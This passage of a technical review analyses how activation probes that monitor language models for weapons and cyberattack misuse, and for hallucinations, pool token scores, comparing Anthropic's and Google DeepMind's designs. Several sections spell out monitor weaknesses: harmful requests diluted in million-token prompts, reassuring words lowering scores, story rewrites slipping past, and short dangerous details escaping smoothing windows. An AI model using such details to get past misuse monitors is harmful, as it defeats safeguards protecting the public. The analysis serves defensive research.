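Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. This softmax weights the losses, so the probe still gives a separate score at every position, whereas the softmax rule of McKenzie and colleagues weights the scores and produces one number per text.

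As a rough illustration, suppose $\bar z_t$ is −5 at the pesticide essay's 960 harmless positions and 3 at its 40 harmful ones. With equal weights, the average loss is 4.81, nearly all of it from harmless positions that the probe correctly rates as harmless. With softmax weights, those 960 positions receive 0.8% of the total weight, and the loss falls to 0.09. Rating the opening of the essay as harmless therefore adds little to the loss.

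In a harmless exchange, by contrast, errors get most of the weight. If a passage on toxic doses raises the score at 16 positions to 3 while the other 984 stay at −5, those 16 get 98% of the weight. The loss is then 3.0, compared with 0.06 under equal weights. This suits a system in which one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer. Weighting by $|\bar z_t|$ would not work, because it would penalize confident harmless scores at the start of an exchange that later turns harmful.

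At the start of training, all scores are near 0, so the softmax weights all positions about equally, and the first corrections resemble those from copied labels. It separates harmful positions from harmless ones only as harmless exchanges push down the scores of ordinary content.

Averaging over 16 tokens reduces the effect of false spikes. If 15 tokens in a window score −5, the remaining one would need a score of 75 to bring the average to 0. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that a harmful passage should produce high scores over many consecutive tokens.

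Smoothing also delays a flag. In use, the system replaces the window with an EMA of the raw scores. With a weight of 0.1, the value that He and colleagues use for this kind of probe, a run of tokens scoring 6 lifts the average from 0 past a threshold of 3 after seven tokens. If the average starts at −5 because the probe has scored the earlier text as very likely harmless, the same run takes 13 tokens to cross the threshold. The 2025 design doesn't have this extra delay, because its probabilities can't fall below 0. A delay of 13 tokens makes little difference for instructions that run to several paragraphs, but a single dose or ingredient might already be on the user's screen by then.

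### What the probe achieves alone and as part of a system

The probe in these experiments reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. The test set has about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer without being flagged at any point. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector refuses 0.1% of WildChat.

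The attack success rate is about 1.4% with both the softmax-weighted loss and the smoothing. Removing either raises the rate, and removing both gives the highest rate. Probes that read fewer layers also let more attacks through. Performance improves as the window grows to about 16 tokens and then declines, as one would expect when the window is longer than much of the evidence.

They also tried training on the running maximum, the highest probability reached so far, which more closely matches a system that stops at the first flag. This did worse than the softmax-weighted loss, perhaps because only the top-scoring position receives corrections, as with the plain maximum. Shifting gradually from ordinary token probabilities to the running maximum during training also did worse.

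The probe outperformed a dedicated classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and nearly matched one built from Haiku 4.5. However, the tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, far short of the prompts on which Kramár and colleagues tested EMA pooling. A flag on the last sentence also counted as a successful defence even if the user had already read everything before it, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may understate the success of attacks. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the dedicated classifiers did, although all the detectors had the same refusal rate on general conversation.

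In the deployed system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, all of which it would have blocked if it had acted alone at the same threshold. The full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 110 of those escalated.

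Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works well because they make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, their rankings of exchanges agreed less than those of two dedicated classifiers did. Together, they let through far fewer attacks than either did alone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, it is the share of all production queries that the system flagged, and some of those flags may have been correct. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the first published system's 0.38%. But the paper's own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%, so adding the probe did not reduce refusals.

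Adding the probe cut computation to about an eighth of what the two-stage system needed without one. There is only weak evidence that it also made the system harder to break. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the previous system, and at that rate one would expect 1.7 in 198,000.

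### Technical terms and false alarms

He et al. begin with the problem of false alarms on harmless science. They argue that both the maximum and the softmax reward a probe for giving very high scores to a few telltale terms. During training, the highest-scoring window dominates the loss, so the probe can do well by recognising the name of a pathogen without learning what the user wants to do with it. In one of their examples, the 16-token design of Cunningham, Wei et al. flags a request from a novelist who wants names for a fictional disease and suggests "Neo-Ebola".

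Independent work on prompts supports the diagnosis. *False Sense of Security* (2026) finds that probes for malicious inputs learn trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and that simple methods based on short word sequences perform comparably. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation classifiers on XSTest, which contains safe prompts worded like dangerous ones. With thresholds low enough to catch 95% of the harmful texts in the paper's own corpus, the classifiers wrongly blocked between 79.6% and 100% of these safe prompts. An operator who allowed only 0.1% false alarms would set a much higher threshold, so these figures don't predict how often a deployed system would refuse. They do suggest that the token scores often measure how dangerous a topic is, and no pooling rule can determine intent from such scores.

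He and colleagues change training in two ways. They compare the label with one number per text, the mean of the eight highest 16-token window scores. They also penalize variance among the window scores within a text, which discourages sharp spikes.

The penalty applies only to harmless texts. Most tokens in a harmful exchange are harmless, so the window scores should vary, and penalizing that variation would weaken the signal the probe uses. The results are consistent with this, though the differences are small. On chemical texts with Llama-3.1-8B, the log-space AUROC is 80.96% without the penalty, 81.68% with the penalty on harmless texts, and 80.95% with the penalty on all texts. The standard deviations are above 2 points, so these values alone aren't enough to rank the three settings. On biological texts, the penalty on harmless texts adds 1.8 to 3.3 points, depending on the model.

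According to He and colleagues, the method improves the TPR at a 1% FPR by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. That could be a rise from 20% to 27% or from 70% to 95%, so it doesn't indicate how many harmful exchanges still get through. The log-space AUROC shows more clearly where the method helps. The table compares the new design with that of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, averaging over the test sets in each domain.

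| Model | Domain | Softmax-weighted windows | Top 8 windows with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biological | 65.4% | 82.2% |
| | Chemical | 78.9% | 81.7% |
| | General high-stakes | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Biological | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| | Chemical | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| | General high-stakes | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | Biological | 70.5% | 84.6% |
| | Chemical | 76.4% | 78.1% |
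| | General high-stakes | 68.2% | 67.9% |

The large gains are all in biology, mostly on the harder of the two biology test sets. With Qwen3-8B, the new rule gains about 7 points on the easier set and about 32 on the harder one. With Gemma2-9B, an ordinary softmax over single tokens scores 73.1% on the harder set and the new rule scores 74.0%, so the windows and the penalty improve very little on a much simpler method.

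On McKenzie and colleagues' general high-stakes conversations, the plain mean and the attention probe both outperform the new rule on all three models by the log-space measure, the attention probe by 2.4 to 4.4 points. By ordinary AUROC, the new rule ranks first on every model. The log-space result would be expected if the evidence is spread through the whole conversation, because a rule that uses only eight windows discards much of it.

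The choice of activations can matter more than the pooling rule. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. He et al. got better results from the outputs of individual components within the layers. On chemical texts with Llama-3.1-8B, this change improved performance by 12 points, more than four times the gain from the new pooling rule.

### Do fewer false alarms explain the gains?

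If isolated technical terms were the main problem, the new rule should help most where harmless texts contain such terms. The chemical tests include both harmless chemistry questions from WildChat and a random sample of its other conversations. With Gemma2-9B, the new rule gains 4.4 points against the chemistry questions and 0.5 against the other conversations, which fits this explanation. The gains are 8.2 and 6.4 with Qwen3-8B, and 4.1 and 3.9 with Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the improvement on those two models must have another cause.

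He and colleagues also built a test for this failure. They combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, and kept the 448 prompts that a language model rated as clearly harmless. Every probe and a fine-tuned classifier did worse on this set than on the ordinary biological tests. The new rule beat the softmax-weighted windows by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B, but another probe beat the new rule on both models. These gains are modest for the test most relevant to the argument, although ordinary AUROC may hide larger gains at a low FPR.

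Harmless texts full of technical terms are still hard to classify. Most of the probes flagged questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease, and He and colleagues report that their probe performs less well in long professional discussions. Many windows score highly in such texts, so requiring several high windows does not prevent false positives.

### Eight windows can contain one spike

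The new rule is meant to require evidence from several parts of the text, but its windows overlap. A single token belongs to 16 consecutive windows, so all eight windows in the average can contain the same high-scoring token. The table shows the results for a 1,000-token text in which one uninterrupted run of tokens scores 6 each and all other tokens score 0. The last row shows a hypothetical rule with windows that don't overlap.

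| Rule | 1 token | 5 tokens | 16 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole text | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Peak of an EMA, $\alpha=0.5$ | 3.00 | 5.81 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Peak of an EMA, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.60 | 2.46 | 4.89 | 5.91 |
| Highest 16-token window | 0.38 | 1.88 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Mean of the 8 highest windows, overlapping | 0.38 | 1.88 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| Mean of the 8 highest windows, separate | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 1.88 |

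The eight-window rule gives the same score as the highest window for a single token or any run of up to nine tokens, because at least eight windows contain the whole run. It lowers the score only for runs of 10 to 22 tokens, by at most an eighth. It therefore slightly lowers the score of a harmful 16-token sentence but not that of an isolated technical term.

It doesn't reward scattered evidence either. Ten spikes of equal height, far apart, score the same as one, since the first already fills all eight places. With non-overlapping windows, ten spikes would score eight times as much as one. The averaging over 16 tokens, which the earlier design already had, protects both rules against isolated terms.

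In use, He and colleagues feed the probe's token scores into an EMA with a weight of 0.1 and base the decision on its peak, without counting windows. The eight-window rule therefore affects only training, and its benefit must come from the token scores the probe learns to give. The rule may help because real scores are noisy, so the eight highest windows may come from several passages, and equal weights spread the training corrections more evenly than a softmax does. The experiments with different numbers of windows don't settle whether this is right. Performance rose from four windows to eight and fell at 16, yet an isolated high-scoring token can fill all 16 places as easily as four.

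Separate windows would come closer to the stated aim but would be much less sensitive. Eight of them cover 128 tokens, so the 40 harmful tokens in the pesticide essay would score only 1.88, the same as five adjacent tokens score under the overlapping rule. Any rule that requires independent evidence from eight places in an answer will miss one that is harmful in a single place.

Content shorter than a window is harder to detect. With a threshold of 3, a run of tokens scoring 6 must last eight tokens to trigger the 16-token window and seven to trigger the slower EMA. A dose or the name of a reagent may take only four or five. The probe can still catch it if the activations of later tokens carry the same information and keep the scores high. He and colleagues found that EMA weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 did worse than 0.1 on both biological and chemical tests and for both training rules, which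 suggests that the evidence in their harmful examples usually lasts for many tokens. The faster average of the 2025 design could still be better for detecting a single dangerous detail in an otherwise ordinary answer.

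## Google DeepMind's Gemini probes: million-token prompts

Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens, 50 times the length at which Anthropic's tests truncated exchanges. Such a prompt can hold several code repositories, and a user can put a request for help with a cyberattack anywhere among them. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes detect these requests. They applied the probes to prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to its answers. Their findings informed the misuse detectors that Google runs on Gemini.

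### Short texts for training, long ones for testing

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. Security experts collected and labelled the attack prompts, such as a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, which makes a database run an attacker's commands. Most of the harmless prompts came from ordinary user traffic and from Gemini's training data.

The researchers made long harmless test prompts by taking coding requests from users, asking Gemini to recall related code repositories, and adding that code until the prompt was almost as long as Gemini allows. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. The request always stays in one piece, so the test favours rules that detect a single patch of strong evidence and doesn't cover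 attacks whose parts are scattered through the code.

The researchers used 812 long harmless prompts. They removed long attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data, and nearly all the published miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231 attacks.

### MultiMax and rolling attention

Kramár and colleagues propose two pooling rules for long texts. In both, a small neural network first turns each activation $x_t$ into a shorter vector $y_t$. In the first rule, MultiMax, each of $H$ heads has its own scoring vector $v_h$. Each head scores every token and keeps its highest score, and the probe adds up the results:

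$$Z=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_t\; v_h^\top y_t.$$

Suppose one head responds to attack tools and another to targets. Over four tokens, the first head gives scores of 0, 5, 0 and 1, and the second gives 0, 0, 4 and 1. The maxima are 5 and 4, so the MultiMax score is 9. Adding the two scores at each token and then taking a single maximum would give only 5. MultiMax can therefore combine a tool named in one file with a target named in another, but it also combines false spikes from the two heads.

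The second rule joins the rolling windows of McKenzie and colleagues to an attention probe. Each token has a token score $z_j$ and an attention score $a_j$, as in an ordinary attention probe, but the weights apply only within a window of ten tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}e^{a_j}}.$$

Each head outputs the highest $\bar z_t$ in the text, and there are ten heads by default. A token shares weight with nine neighbours rather than with 900,000 other tokens. If one token in a window scores 6, the other nine score 0, and all ten have the same attention score, the window scores 0.6. If the high-scoring token's attention score is 3 higher than its neighbours', it gets 69% of the weight and the window scores 4.1. A lone false spike therefore has little effect unless it also has a high attention score.

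Rolling windows also limit how much reassuring words can lower the probe's score. In an ordinary attention probe, one such word can draw weight away from a spike anywhere in the text. With rolling windows, if "patched" directly follows "exploit", the window that ends at "exploit" excludes "patched", and the maximum can come from that window. To cancel the spike, reassuring words must appear on both sides of it, close enough together that no ten-token window fits between them. This makes padding a weaker attack, but it also means that a harmless explanation two lines away can fail to lower the score, unless it changes the activations in the window itself.

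All these rules can run while the model reads. MultiMax stores one running maximum per head, and rolling attention also stores the scores of the last ten tokens. An ordinary attention probe seems to need all its old scores, because every new token changes every weight, but Kramár and colleagues show that a simple update is enough:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(z_t-A_{t-1}),\qquad \beta_t=\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{a_j}}.$$

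$A_t$ is the pooled score after $t$ tokens, and the only other number to store is the sum in the denominator. That sum keeps growing, so a token near the end of a long prompt has little effect on $A_t$ unless its attention score is very high.

### Misses and false alarms on long prompts

The table shows how the probes did on the long prompts. In the rows for MultiMax and attention, the default is ten heads.

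| Probe | Rule in training | Rule in use | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | Mean | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| EMA | Mean | Peak of moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, attention-trained | Attention | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | Maximum per head | Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.76% |
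| MultiMax, 20 heads | Maximum per head | Maximum per head | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (the selected probe) | Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling attention with a hard maximum | Rolling attention | Maximum per head | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | Attention | Attention | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The linear mean fails because averaging over so many tokens dilutes the signal from the request. The attention probe can in principle ignore the code, but the request's tokens then need a much larger lead in attention score than training on short prompts produces. To get half the weight among 900,000 ordinary tokens, a request of 100 tokens would need a lead of 9.1.

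In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. They introduce MultiMax to fix the opposite problem, saying that attention probes suffer "from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that they flag too many harmless prompts. Their other reason for MultiMax, that taking a maximum prevents dilution, does fit these results.

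Training on long prompts fixes the attention probe, so its pooling rule can find the request. However, this training takes 22 times the resources. A million-token prompt's activations take up 16 gigabytes if they are the size of Llama-3.3-70B's and use two bytes per number, so the training data no longer fit in the accelerators' memory and have to be moved in and out repeatedly. This probe's error rates don't correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 231 and 812, so its test prompts may have differed slightly from the other probes'.

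The EMA and MultiMax probes find nearly every attack because the code can't dilute a peak, but they flag many harmless prompts because the highest of 900,000 scores is higher than the highest of a few hundred. Kramár and colleagues also average raw scores, whereas Anthropic averages probabilities, so one token with a score of 20 lifts their EMA from 0 to 10.

Three of the probes take the maximum token score per head when in use, but they were trained differently. They flag 44% of harmless prompts after attention training, 7.8% after MultiMax training and 1.9% after rolling-attention training, while the share of attacks missed rises only from 0% to 1.7%. Attention training corrects each token's score in proportion to the token's weight. A token with almost no weight can have a very high score without affecting the result, so training hardly lowers that score. A hard maximum ignores the weights,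 so it picks out such tokens. Training on the maximum corrects the highest scores directly. Rolling attention may do better still because each token is weighted against only nine neighbours, which makes a high score less likely to go uncorrected. Each figure comes from one trained probe with its own threshold, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Extra heads make the maximum more sensitive to prompt length. If each head's scores are independent standard normal draws, the highest of 100 averages 2.5 and the highest of a million averages 4.9. With ten heads, the sum of these maxima rises from 25 to 49. The random variation in that sum grows only with the square root of the number of heads, so the rise is 5.5 standard deviations with one head, 17 with ten and 25 with twenty. The rolling-attention probe did not have this problem with twenty heads. It flagged 1.0% of long harmless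 prompts and missed 5.2% of attacks.

The best results in the table are too close to rank. The selected probe missed 7 of 231 attacks, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. A probe with no false alarms in 812 prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.4%, four times the 0.1% at which Anthropic set its thresholds.

The choice of rule hardly matters on short texts. Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on input texts from public datasets about ethics, news and truthfulness, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. Over the nine datasets they report, the median AUROC is 0.983 for attention and 0.979 for both MultiMax and rolling attention. Adding text to the prompt may help more. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of malicious prompts, appending a short suffix before reading the activations raised the attention probe's AUROC by 0.8 to 2.3 points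 on average, depending on the model. A suffix that only offered the options A and B worked about as well as one that named the malicious intent.

No comparable test exists for very long model outputs. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline for detecting repetition in a model's written reasoning, so the rule can also be applied to outputs. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* tests answers of up to 1,024 tokens. On these answers, taking the maximum of each feature scored 6.8 to 21.8 AUROC points higher than probes that read a single fixed position.

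### A threshold chosen on short prompts

The error rates in the table depend on each probe's threshold as well as its pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The published test errors match the formula

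$$E=\frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}}+5\,M+2\,F_{\text{hard}}}{57},$$

where $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false alarm rate on short and long ordinary prompts, $M$ is the average miss rate over five kinds of attack, and $F_{\text{hard}}$ is the average false alarm rate on two kinds of hard negatives.

The researchers' overview of their data lists only short attacks and short ordinary prompts for validation. If that list is complete, the weight of 2 didn't affect the choice of thresholds. An appendix also counts other kinds of validation prompts, including long ones. But the thresholds were probably chosen without any long harmless prompts, because a method that puts a weight of 50 on false alarms would be unlikely to choose a threshold that flags 82% of them.

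Under this formula, one percentage point of false alarms on long prompts raises the error as much as 25 points of missed long attacks. The attention probe's test error is 3.53%, of which missed long attacks contribute only 1.5 points. MultiMax finds almost every long attack, but its test error is 5.35%, so it does worse on the study's main measure than the attention probe it was meant to improve on.

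Suppose, in the statistical model of independent normal scores, that 100 signal tokens, each raised by 4, are hidden among 900,000 ordinary ones. With a threshold set for texts of that length at an FPR of 1%, the maximum catches more than 99% of such texts but the mean catches only 3%, so the mean fails because of its pooling rule. The maximum fails when its threshold comes from 1,000-token texts, because it then flags practically every harmless text of 900,000 tokens.

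A second set of results allows a rough check. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which leads to stricter thresholds, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. They published results for both weights. Each cell below gives the share of long attacks missed, then the share of long harmless prompts flagged.

| Probe | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
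|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 99.13% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Attention | 87.88% / 0.0% | 92.21% / 0.0% |
| EMA | 1.73% / 13.55% | 4.76% / 4.19% |
| MultiMax, attention-trained | 0.0% / 43.97% | 2.16% / 3.82% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% / 82.14% | 0.87% / 23.40% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% / 1.23% | 9.96% / 0.37% |

For the attention-trained MultiMax probe, false alarms drop from 44% to 4%, and only 2% of long attacks get through. Most of its false alarms therefore seem to come from a threshold that was too low for long prompts, as the model predicts. The comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect, because the researchers apparently also picked a different trained copy of some probes under the new weights. The attention probe's miss rate on known jailbreaks fell from 2.40% to 1.65%, which a stricter threshold can't explain, since on the same probe it could only let more attacks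 through.

With the stricter threshold, the attention-trained MultiMax probe misses 24% of attacks in short prompts, up from 8%. An operator could avoid this by using a higher threshold only for long prompts. The operator would have to score long harmless prompts to set that threshold but wouldn't have to train on them, which would avoid most of the 22-fold cost. Kramár and colleagues don't report testing this.

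The attention probe would need a lower threshold to catch the attacks it missed in long prompts. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so there may be room to lower it. The published error rates cover only one threshold, so they can't show how well the probe's scores separate attacks from harmless prompts. An AUROC computed on the long prompts alone would show this.

The threshold also explains some of the results on disguised attacks. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them. The attention-trained MultiMax probe missed only 4%, mostly because it flags any kind of text so readily. It also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security.

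### A hundred trained copies of each probe

Probes of the same design can turn out quite different depending on their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. Compared with a median copy, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The choice of design matters more, since the median copy has a test error of 2.7% for rolling attention and 6.4% for the linear mean.

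Probes that use a hard maximum vary the most from copy to copy. With 20 heads, the rolling-attention probe that switches to a hard maximum when it is used has a test error of 7.6% for the median copy, 4.5% for the selected copy and 2.2% for the copy that happened to do best on the test set. Because of this variation, the researchers preferred rolling attention without the hard maximum, even though the two had similar test errors.

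The best attention copy has a test error of 1.8%, lower than that of the selected copy of any other probe. It is very unlikely to miss 88% of the long attacks, because those misses alone would add 1.5 percentage points to its error. Some attention probes trained on short prompts therefore probably work on long ones, but validating on short prompts doesn't show which.

The researchers resampled the 100 copies and estimate that the selected probe outperforms the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It outperforms the hard-maximum version and the best design from an automated search about half the time. These estimates account for variation from the random starts but not from the choice of test prompts, so they overstate the certainty of the first comparison.

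### A search that arrived at the maximum

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and closed roughly half the gap in test error between that probe and a perfect one.

An early design from the search is MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final one computes a vector $u_t$ at each token, in which learned gates scale each number up or down, and pools it in both directions:

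$$\big(\max_t u_t,\; -\min_t u_t\big).$$

The maximum and minimum are taken separately for each dimension. Keeping the minimum preserves strongly negative values, which ordinary max pooling discards. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts, rates similar to those of rolling attention.

The score that guided AlphaEvolve's search included errors on long attacks, so the search favoured designs that could detect them. This means the result is not independent support for the maximum. Kramár and colleagues describe the design as trained only on short prompts, but that is true only of its weights. The attention and MultiMax probes were designed without this guidance.

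### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that classifies the prompt. Kramár and colleagues combine the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini to classify. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, every prompt that the probe scores as suspicious goes to the second classifier.

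To choose the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every validation prompt to Gemini. They then let the probe decide the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts, one group at a time, each time choosing the group that adds the least error per Gemini call avoided. The error sometimes falls, because the probe is right about some prompts that Gemini gets wrong. The combination with the lowest error uses two fixed thresholds and no random choices. With random choices, an attacker could resubmit a prompt until it got through by chance.

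Gemini 2.5 Flash has a test error of 2.04% on its own, and the selected probe has 2.64%. Combining them gives a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of Flash. The researchers give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals of most combinations overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

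Deferral can't catch an attack whose score has been diluted far below the lower threshold, as would happen to most long attacks under the linear mean. It can correct false alarms more easily. If the attention-trained MultiMax probe sent every prompt it flagged to Flash, Flash would have to read 44% of the long harmless prompts. Flash wrongly flags 0.7% of long harmless prompts, so the combined false alarm rate would be 0.3% if the two make independent errors. But reading that many million-token prompts would cancel much of the saving.

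The second classifier has to handle long prompts too. Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, twice as many as the selected probe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, missed 55%, so if the probe flagged a long attack and passed it to Flash Lite, Flash Lite would miss it more often than not.

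## Hallucination detection: a few wrong words in an answer

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. If a chatbot writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869, only the year is wrong; she was born in 1867. Research on detecting such errors uses the model's own answers, so it tests pooling of per-token signals on outputs rather than prompts.

Most of these detectors learn from response-level labels. Another language model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks the whole answer as true or false. The detector has to learn from many such labels that only the year in the sentence matters.

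### One label for many tokens

Multiple instance learning was developed for labels of this kind. Dietterich and colleagues studied them in 1997 for molecules, which can take many shapes and count as active if at least one shape is active. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the standard assumption as a formula. Each item $k$ in a bag has a label $y_k$ of 0 or 1, which stays unknown during training, and the label of the bag is

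$$Y=\max_k y_k.$$

If a 20-token answer is true, all 20 of its token labels must be 0. If the answer is false, at least one token label is 1, which rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of labels, the one with all 0s. A detector therefore gets direct examples of ordinary tokens, but it must infer which tokens are wrong from what false answers contain and true answers lack.

Language doesn't fit this assumption perfectly. Ilse and colleagues assume that the items have no order and don't depend on one another, but each activation depends on earlier tokens, so activations after "1869" may also contain evidence of the error. An answer can also be false without any single word being false, for instance if it credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery. A judge who only checks whether an answer names the right city may mark it correct despite a wrong date.

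Ilse and colleagues replace the maximum with learned weights, as an attention probe does, but they compute the weights with a small network. An item with vector $h_k$ gets the weight

$$a_k=\frac{e^{w^\top\tanh(Vh_k)}}{\sum_j e^{w^\top\tanh(Vh_j)}},$$

where training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, an unusually large activation can't claim unlimited weight. They tested the method on images, including microscope images of tissue, where it outperformed other pooling methods.

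They also argue that averaging works badly for pooling item scores but can work for pooling item vectors. The two give the same result with a linear probe, but both hallucination detectors described next use a nonlinear function. The first scores each token and then pools the scores, while the second pools the features and then scores the result.

### HaMI: training on the highest-scoring tokens

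*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) presents a detector called HaMI. A two-layer network gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and HaMI averages the $k$ highest scores, where $k = \lfloor n/10 \rfloor + 1$ for an answer of $n$ tokens. For a 15-token answer, $k=2$, so averaging is close to taking the maximum. For a 1,000-token answer, $k=101$, so if five tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is only 0.14.

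Training compares false answers with true ones. If $\bar f^{+}$ is the mean of the top $k$ scores in a false answer and $\bar f^{-}$ is the same for a true answer, the loss is

$$L=1-\bar f^{+}+\bar f^{-}.$$

Suppose the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the false answer and 0.3 and 0.1 in the true one. The loss is then $1-0.8+0.2=0.4$. The next training step raises the two selected scores in the false answer and lowers the two in the true answer.

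At first the selection is mostly arbitrary, and HaMI may pick the word "born" in the false sentence about Curie, so training raises that word's score. But "born" also appears in true answers, where training lowers its score again. Over many answers, these changes cancel out for ordinary words, while scores keep rising for tokens whose activations differ between false and true answers. A similar principle applies when He and colleagues train on their eight highest-scoring windows.

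HaMI adds a penalty of $(f_i-f_{i-1})^2$ for each pair of neighbouring tokens with scores $f_{i-1}$ and $f_i$. If scores jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and straight back, the total penalty is 1.28, but if they pass through 0.5 on the way up and down, it is 0.64. Niu and colleagues want neighbours to have similar scores because each token depends on those before it, and because the most informative token may be next to the wrong word. They don't report how well HaMI works without this penalty, so the penalty's benefit is unknown.

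For the last component, the language model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups answers with the same meaning. If a share $P$ of these samples agrees with an answer, HaMI multiplies every activation in that answer by $1+P$. With six samples, an answer that five of them share gets a factor of 1.83, and one that matches no other sample gets 1.17. The factor is the same at every token, so it adds evidence about the answer as a whole but not about which tokens are wrong.

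*Max-pooling Network Revisited*, by Shota Fujikawa and Issei Sato, offers an explanation for why multiplication helps. In the trained networks they measured, larger activations lower the hallucination score on average. True answers have higher agreement than false ones, so their scores fall further. In the training data for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, agreement averaged 0.91 for true answers and 0.43 for false ones.

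Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on questions about trivia, Wikipedia articles, Google searches and biomedicine. The models answered from memory, and GPT-4.1 labelled the answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four question sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token (SAPLMA) | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.770 |
| HaMI without agreement | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
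| HaMI | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

On the two smaller models, agreement adds more than moving from the last token to the top $k$, but it is slow, taking 7.6 to 46 seconds per question. Average surprisal, which measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, can replace agreement and needs only one answer. It added 0.4 to 1.8 points in the four cases tested, compared with 2.0 to 4.3 for agreement. In Fujikawa and Sato's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, agreement alone reached an average AUROC of 0.834, slightly above the 0.825 of HaMI without agreement.

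Niu and colleagues tested token selection on its own by keeping the agreement factor and replacing the top $k$ with one fixed position. HaMI beat both fixed positions, the first token by more than the last. Its lead over the last token was 0.7 points where answers averaged 10 tokens, 3.0 at 13.5, 1.2 at 15 and 2.2 at 17.5. These leads show no clear trend with length, although Niu and colleagues suggest that selection helps more as answers get longer. Results were stable when they varied $k$ from a single token to about a fifth of the answer, so on answers this short the top-$k$ rule has little advantage over the plain maximum.

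HaMI transferred fairly well to new kinds of questions. When it was trained on one question set and tested on another, it beat the last-token classifier by 7% to 9%. But the test sets had only about 400 answers each, and Niu and colleagues compared HaMI only with single token positions, not with the mean over all tokens.

### A separate maximum for each feature

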